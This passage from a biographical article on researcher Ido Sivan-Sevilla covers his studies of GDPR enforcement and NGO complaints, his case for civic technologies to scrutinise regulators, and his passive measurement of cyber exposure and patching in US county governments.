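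Sivan-Sevilla called the study exploratory and said that fsQCA can't establish a cause. Four conditions make 16 possible combinations, and the 18 authorities cover only nine. The answers may also mislead, because an authority that wants a larger budget has a reason to call its resources insufficient, and officials may describe the strategy they would like to follow. The study can show that strategies differed and that stated strategy was a poor predictor of action, at least among the authorities that replied. It gives weaker support to the idea that more money would close the gap.

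Ireland is missing from the sample. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", the authority in the country where a company has its European base leads cross-border cases against it, which puts many of the largest technology companies under the Irish authority. In *5 years* (2023), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called Ireland the bottleneck of European enforcement. The Irish authority's budget was among the EU's five largest, and the Council concluded that lack of funding did not appear to be the main cause. Funding could still be the obstacle in Romania.

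Later figures confirm that fines are rare. *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb, found that on average 1.3 per cent of cases before the authorities end in a fine. This is much lower than most of Sivan-Sevilla's percentages because noyb counted all cases, while he counted only those in which the authority made an enforcement decision.

One remedy for uneven national enforcement is for the EU to do more of the work itself. In *Supranational Security States for National Security Problems* (2023), Sivan-Sevilla studied when the EU does this in another field, security. He traced three decades of reform in export controls, network security and border security, and found three arrangements, in which EU institutions guide national governments, mobilise their resources or produce security directly. He attributed the differences to earlier institutional choices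 and to crises.

### Enforcement by NGOs

Article 80 of the GDPR lets NGOs represent people before the authorities. In 2023, Sivan-Sevilla, Inbar Mizrahi-Borohovich and Abraham Newman published *The civic transformation of data privacy implementation in Europe*, a study of how 13 NGOs had used such opportunities. Mizrahi-Borohovich was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Haifa, and Newman is a professor of government at Georgetown University.

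The three sorted the NGOs' activities by scope (national or transnational) and by whether the goal was direct, to help individual citizens, or strategic, to change how authorities and companies apply the law. They used the NGOs' GDPR complaints and the news articles on their websites from 2018 to 2022. The NGOs had converged on transnational, strategic work, which reduced the differences between countries in cross-border cases but left national authorities much discretion in domestic cases.

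Sivan-Sevilla described the benefits and drawbacks of NGO involvement in enforcement to Robinson (2023), in *Europe's Data Privacy Revolution*. NGOs bring legal and technical expertise that ordinary complainants lack, and can press several authorities at once. Complaints from two NGOs led to the French authority's fine against Google in January 2019, one of the first major GDPR penalties. But NGOs can choose their cases, and they pick those that affect millions of people. Someone whose local banker mishandles personal data may get no help from either an NGO or an overworked authority.

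The evidence is probably biased in the same direction, because an NGO is more likely to write a news article about a case against Google than about one against a local bank. The complaints are a better source on this point. The sample also includes only organisations that had taken up GDPR work, so the result describes active NGOs and gives little indication of how many others stayed out.

NGOs still depend on the authorities that hear their complaints. noyb has filed around 800 enforcement cases, according to PPC Land's *GDPR pros want less paperwork, not fewer rights*. Clifford Chance's *Belgian DPA decision on noyb cookie complaints* (2025) explains that the Belgian authority dismissed some of noyb's complaints about cookies because noyb had instructed the complainants to visit particular websites so that they could complain. Belgian law does not let an association act without a mandate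 from someone affected, and the authority thought noyb had created standing artificially. In the 2022 study, the Belgian authority was among those that accepted complaints from anyone.

The EU has since changed the procedure for cross-border cases. During the negotiations, EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, complained that wealthy companies could delay cases for years. NGOs also feared that complainants would lose their right to take part. The regulation that the EU adopted in November 2025 sets common criteria for accepting complaints and a general limit of 15 months for investigations, which authorities can extend by 12 months in complex cases. It applies from April 2027. The deadlines address the delays, but an authority with too few experts may meet them by investigating less thoroughly.

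### Scrutiny of those who carry out the law

The 2023 essay is Sivan-Sevilla's main public statement on AI regulation. The leaders of the G7 had just called for "guardrails" on AI, the head of OpenAI had advised Congress to pass safety rules, and several commentators wanted new agencies. Sivan-Sevilla replied that good laws often fail because of those who carry them out. In 2021, he had argued that the EU's weak data protection authorities cast doubt on its readiness for AI, since many AI systems rely on personal data.

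He wanted outside scrutiny of regulators, technology companies and state agencies. Regulators may lack the resources or the will to act. Companies have wide latitude in how they comply, and the public often learns of abuses only from whistleblowers. Police forces and benefits offices use surveillance tools and algorithms out of public view. He cited machine learning software that had contributed to wrongful arrests and algorithms that had denied eligible people health care or unemployment benefits.

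His remedy was civic technologies, the community-built tools that *Regulatory CI* also calls for. Some already existed:

- For regulators, noyb's GDPRhub is a public wiki of GDPR decisions, and GDPRxiv at the University of Iowa collects rulings and guidance automatically.
- For companies, researchers had used OpenWPM, the browser from his own tracking studies, in 70 peer-reviewed publications by late 2022. AppCensus records what mobile apps collect and send.
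- For state agencies, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto had exposed governments that used Pegasus spyware against journalists and activists. Sivan-Sevilla was also building a tool to find vulnerable computers in American local government.

Sivan-Sevilla asked regulators to publish enforcement data continuously and in machine-readable form, so that researchers could compare cases over time without having to send reminders for a year. He also said that companies should open their algorithms to inspection, and that governments should keep a public register of the technologies they use and what they use them for.

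Sivan-Sevilla concedes that the most alarming practices probably take place on company and government servers, where outside researchers cannot directly observe them. This had already limited his tracking studies, and it equally limits the study of an AI model that ranks job applicants on a company's server. He therefore wanted new legal duties of transparency as well as better tools.

One problem with his argument is that somebody must enforce those duties too. A company that ignores a privacy law may also ignore a law that requires it to open its algorithms. Researchers can also supply better evidence faster than an authority can use it. The Dutch authority investigated 0.2 per cent of the 27,854 complaints it received in 2019, and more complaints from researchers would not have given it more investigators. Civic technologies are most likely to help where a court, a journalist or a well-staffed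 regulator is ready to act on the evidence they produce.

The request for machine-readable data came from an earlier submission to the Federal Trade Commission, which was considering rules on commercial surveillance. In *Public Comment for FTC's Commercial Surveillance ANPR*, Sivan-Sevilla, Nissenbaum and Parham (2022) argued that notice and consent might itself be an "unfair and deceptive" practice, the legal standard the agency enforces. They used contextual integrity to discuss limits on what data companies collect and why. They also considered how outside intermediaries and civil rights agencies could join in enforcement, and outlined the three learning cycles that later became part of *Regulatory CI*.

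Sivan-Sevilla returned to state agencies in a 2023 conference paper, *Power with(out) responsibility?*, which compares "effective accountability" across governments' uses of algorithms. His 2026 curriculum vitae lists the paper among his refereed presentations but not among his journal articles. In 2024 he argued for civic technologies at the annual conference of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

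### The argument and the new AI laws

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, partly adopts the idea of a public register. Public authorities must record their use of many high-risk AI systems in an EU database, though the public cannot see the entries for police, migration and border control.

The Act has not yet fully tested his argument. Civil society groups warned that the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would delay enforcement and reduce transparency duties, as CADE's *Civil society groups warn EU* reports. The amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Legislators made this change openly, so scrutiny of regulators and companies would not have prevented it. The American health privacy law in his thesis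 also went years without binding standards.

In the United States, the immediate obstacle is a lack of federal rules. In May 2025, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress that taking offenders to court protected consumers better than spending years on a rule, according to Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026). In January 2026, Chris Mufarrige, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said he saw "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). Civic technologies could still supply evidence for lawsuits, but they can't measure compliance with rules the agency has not written.

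## Maryland teaching, county cybersecurity and the return to Jerusalem, 2021–2026

From 2021 Sivan-Sevilla held a post in Maryland's College of Information and an affiliation with the School of Public Policy. He researched tracking and enforcement, taught security and technology policy, and worked with two colleagues to measure how exposed American county governments are to hackers.

### Courses and students

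Sivan-Sevilla's graduate classes were small. According to his 2026 curriculum vitae, Information Risk Management never had more than six students, and Foundations of Cybersecurity had between three and 13. In 2023 he used a $19,000 university grant to rebuild Information Risk Management, which covers the risks organisations run by depending on information systems, so that students worked on real problems. He also redesigned the cybersecurity syllabus that year to keep up with the field. For spring 2025 he developed three short undergraduate classes on ethical hacking, the practice of breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses.

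His largest class was Governing Algorithms & Algorithmic Governance, which had 16 students in fall 2024. He developed and taught it with the computer scientist Gabriel Kaptchuk for graduate students from both their departments. According to the University of Maryland's course description, the course covered the role of automated decisions in markets, societies and policymaking, and how the meanings of terms such as fairness, transparency and accountability differ between policy and computing. Students from the two fields had to work through trade-offs together and reach a consensus. For fall 2025, the university rewrote the description around AI and the regulatory problems it creates or worsens.

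Sivan-Sevilla is listed as supervising one doctoral dissertation, "The Productization of Privacy" by Patrick Parham, his co-author on the adtech papers. He also supervised seven undergraduates, most of them for a year or less. Parthav Poudel, a computer science student who started in 2023, stayed longer. Poudel co-wrote two of the tracking studies and, according to The CyberWire's *Protecting the Neglected*, supported the research on counties.

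### Scanning the counties

American counties run elections and school districts, supply water, and coordinate police and emergency services, often with little money for security. Sivan-Sevilla said in Rubrik's *Measuring County Cyber Risk with Dr. Ido Sivan Sevilla* (2026) that the security industry needs wealthy clients such as banks, and that he wanted to help organisations that could not afford it. He worked with Mark McDermott and Charles Harry, a former National Security Agency intelligence officer who taught at Maryland's School of Public Policy.

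They wanted to measure the counties' attack surface, the internet-facing devices and services that an attacker could try to enter. AFCEA's *A Crucial First Look at the Nation’s Cyber Attack Surfaces* explains that they used passive reconnaissance to avoid disturbing or weakening any county's systems. They took their data from sources such as Shodan and Censys, which continuously scan the internet and keep searchable records of the machines that respond. They then used a Python program to combine the records for the counties' web platforms and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) and add known flaws in the software.

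In *Measuring the size and severity of the integrated cyber attack surface* (2025), Harry, Sivan-Sevilla and McDermott report 42,735 devices in 3,095 counties, or 98 per cent of all counties. In an earlier version, *Measuring the Integrated Cyber Attack Surface Across US County Government Networks* (2023), Harry, Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues found just over 26,000 devices in 3,108 counties. The counties are unlikely to have added that many devices in such a short time, so the total seems to depend heavily on how thorough the search is.

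Tucker (2025) reports in *UMD Researchers Calculate Cyberattack Risk for All 50 States* that the devices had 51,487 open ports. A port is a numbered channel through which a machine offers a service, such as a website or remote login. The average is about 14 devices per county, but few counties are close to that figure, because a small number of them account for a large share of the exposed services. Delaware and Rhode Island each had fewer than 100 open ports, while Virginia had more than 4,000.

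To measure the severity of the exposure, the three researchers used two separate approaches. The first looks at services and asks how many kinds of attack a county's exposed services might permit. Each county received a score from zero to four, based on four routes:

- **Domain name servers**, which translate website names into IP addresses. Attackers can use badly configured ones to flood a target with traffic.
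- **Databases** that anyone on the internet can reach, including those running Microsoft SQL, MySQL or PostgreSQL.
- **Remote access and file transfer** through services such as Telnet or Remote Desktop, where weak login rules may let an intruder in.
- **File sharing** through Windows protocols of the kind that the WannaCry ransomware exploited.

In the second approach, the team assessed known software flaws, which security researchers record under CVE ("common vulnerabilities and exposures") numbers. For each flaw found in a county, they considered how much damage an attacker could do with it and how likely attackers were to exploit it. Likelihood matters because attackers use only about 3 to 5 per cent of all CVEs. Harry, Sivan-Sevilla and McDermott found no correlation between the density of flaws and the likelihood of exploitation, so a county that tackled the longest list of flaws first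 could spend its time on the wrong machines.

Populous counties offer more services, which gives attackers more routes to try. But Tucker reports that the risk from software flaws rises as population falls. A large county may therefore benefit most from taking services offline, and a small one from hiring someone to keep its software up to date. The Southeast had the most counties open to all four routes.

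Sivan-Sevilla was most surprised by flaws that should already have been fixed. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and the team found six of them across 19 counties. These are presumably the 19 counties that Tucker said needed to act immediately. In the interview with Rubrik, Sivan-Sevilla recalled that 23 counties had a likelihood of exploitation above 95 per cent. He explained that the team estimated the probability that someone already has a working exploit for a flaw, not the probability that someone will break into a particular county.

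The researchers published only masked maps and named no counties, because identifying them would help an attacker. This was sensible, but it means readers cannot check any county's score against what they know about that county.

### What a scan from outside misses

According to the study, breaking in through an open port often requires a misconfigured service or stolen login details as well. A scan can show that a county offers remote login, but it doesn't normally show whether employees use strong passwords or a second means of identification. It also can't show how far an intruder could get once inside, or whether the county keeps usable backups. When Rubrik's interviewer asked how well counties could recover from an attack, Sivan-Sevilla answered with findings on how fast they fix flaws, which he can measure.

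The scores can err in either direction. Scanning services often infer a flaw from a program's version number, and some suppliers repair their software without changing that number, so a county may look worse than it is. A county with very few exposed machines may look safe but still lose its data because an employee opened a fraudulent email. The scores are therefore more useful for deciding which counties to examine first than for predicting which ones attackers will break into. Testing them as predictions would require comparing them with later break-ins.

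In the same interview, Sivan-Sevilla described a more recent finding of "risk clusters", in which hundreds of counties share the same two or three IP addresses. Some of these addresses belong to suppliers such as PowerSchool, whose software many school boards use. A flaw at one address affects every county that depends on it, and a county may be unable to repair a machine that its supplier runs. A state with little money could protect more people by securing a few shared suppliers first than by helping counties one at a time.

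### How quickly counties repair known flaws

A single scan shows a county's condition on one date, so the team began repeating the scans. In 2025 Sivan-Sevilla presented *Measuring Patch Management in the Wild*, a workshop paper on how responsive counties are to vulnerabilities, at Ohio State University. The method is to take a snapshot every month and check which of the previous month's problems remain.

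Counties repair some flaws at once and ignore others. Some counties consistently respond well and others badly, and Sivan-Sevilla said in the Rubrik interview that the team was still trying to find out why. He gave no figures. The researchers want to turn the results into an index that lets counties compare themselves, which they hope will start a "race to the top".

Repeated scans could also show whether official warnings have any effect. If CISA tells everyone running a certain program to update it, the researchers can see which counties did so and how quickly. This comes close to the measurement of compliance that Sivan-Sevilla called for in his 2023 essay. But while CISA can order federal civilian agencies to repair the flaws in its catalogue, it can only advise counties, so a county that does nothing may be careless without breaking any rule.

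Monthly snapshots also cannot distinguish a repair made after two days from one made after four weeks, and two days may be enough for an attacker. A flaw may disappear from the data without being repaired if the county moved the machine or blocked the scanner.

Sivan-Sevilla expects AI to make slow repairs more dangerous. After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release, he said that such models were good at finding flaws in open-source software and writing code to exploit them, which used to take criminals and governments considerable resources. He thought defenders could also benefit, because an IT manager can now use a language model and the team's published method to map a county's attack surface. He also recommended honeypots, the decoy machines he had worked with as a doctoral student.

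This warning is in some tension with his advice that counties should concentrate on the few flaws that attackers use. Attackers have used so few partly because writing an exploit took skill and time. If AI makes exploits easier and faster to write, attackers may use many more flaws, and priorities based on past attacks would become less reliable. Counties would still have to set priorities, since they cannot repair everything, but they would need to update them much more often.

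Harry and Sivan-Sevilla briefed the National Governors Association on their results, contacted the most exposed local governments and, according to AFCEA, started a pilot project with some counties. With World Bank sponsorship, they have applied the same approach to Zambia's health sector. The Bank had previously judged countries' cyber risk by softer indicators, such as whether a government had a cybersecurity strategy. A scan is a better guide to the state of the machines, but it doesn't show whether anyone is in charge of fixing them. Sivan-Sevilla described the counties' difficulty as organisational and wanted states to help neighbouring counties share expertise.

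### The Tech Policy Hub

In 2024 Sivan-Sevilla founded the University of Maryland's Tech Policy Hub, which studies how governments design and carry out technology policy. The hub brings researchers together with officials, companies and activists from the Washington area. Its four areas are cybersecurity, consumer privacy, information integrity and AI. The county study falls under cybersecurity, and the tracking research is divided between consumer privacy and information integrity.

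The AI work concerns government agencies that use algorithms to make decisions. According to the University of Maryland's *Tech Policy Hub*, one project examines how agencies implement AI policy requirements. It compares judicial, professional and social forms of accountability to see which deals best with the consequences of automated decisions. Sivan-Sevilla had addressed a similar question in his 2023 conference paper on public algorithms. He had also been a co-investigator on two projects funded from Singapore, on public opinion about AI and on deepfakes.

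The Hub held a round table on AI policy with Maryland's Values-Centered AI Initiative in November 2024. In February 2025 it invited an academic and a practitioner to discuss what the Chinese company DeepSeek meant for AI governance. One of the four panels at the first annual meeting that June was also on AI, and each panel was to pair two scholars with two people working in policy.

The June discussion was largely about why research so seldom reaches regulators. According to the University of Maryland Tech Policy Hub's *Annual Event*, universities award tenure mainly for the quality of research rather than its effect on policy, and researchers often fail to put their findings in a form that officials can use. Participants also noted that American states were taking on more technology policy without an equivalent of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body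 that develops technical standards.

Later that month the Hub announced that Lee Tiedrich would join as co-leader and AI fellow. Tiedrich had been a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling and came to Maryland from Duke University, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD INFO College Welcomes Seven New Faculty Members* (2025). She also advised NIST and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of advanced AI that more than 30 countries support.

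Lee Tiedrich's view of regulation is close to Sivan-Sevilla's. In the University of Maryland's *UMD INFO College’s Lee Tiedrich Leads Global Efforts to Shape AI Policy*, she argues that laws need testing methods, shared standards and ways to check whether anyone follows them. But she focuses more on developing these before legislators decide whether to make the rules binding, while Sivan-Sevilla has mostly studied what goes wrong after they pass a law. Tiedrich also co-taught a fall course on algorithmic governance, in which students worked with NIST's former head of AI on the agency's framework for managing AI risks.

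### The joint post in Jerusalem

In 2026 Sivan-Sevilla returned to the Hebrew University, where he had taken his doctorate. He holds a joint post in the Rachel and Selim Benin School of Computer Science and Engineering and the Federmann School of Public Policy and Governance. His curriculum vitae lists this post as senior lecturer, and his Hebrew University profile lists it as assistant professor.

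It is less clear when he left Maryland. His curriculum vitae, last updated in February 2026, has a Jerusalem address but lists both appointments as current. Rubrik introduced him as a member of both universities in the interview it posted in June. In July, the University of Maryland's directory still listed him as an assistant professor, but one not accepting new doctoral students. The Hebrew University and the Federmann Cyber Security Center, however, both describe Maryland as a previous employer. The appointments probably overlapped for part of the year. Universities are often slow to remove people from their directories, so the July entry is weak evidence that he still worked at Maryland.

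In Jerusalem he continues the research he began in the United States. In Postdoc Israel's *Dr. Ido Sivan-Sevilla*, he says that his lab develops public methods for studying attack surfaces, privacy in context, disinformation and accountability. He wants to apply them to the web, mobile apps, virtual reality and public AI systems. He told Rubrik that everything starts after legislation, and his longer-term aim is still the adaptive regulation that he and Benthall proposed.

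His February curriculum vitae lists no publications dated 2026, and in the Rubrik interview he described the work on shared county addresses as an upcoming paper. He was an area chair, helping to oversee the review of submissions, for the 2026 conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, a leading venue for research on the social effects of algorithms. CPDP's *Ido Sivan-Sevilla* lists him as a remote speaker for the Hebrew University at its conference on privacy and data protection.
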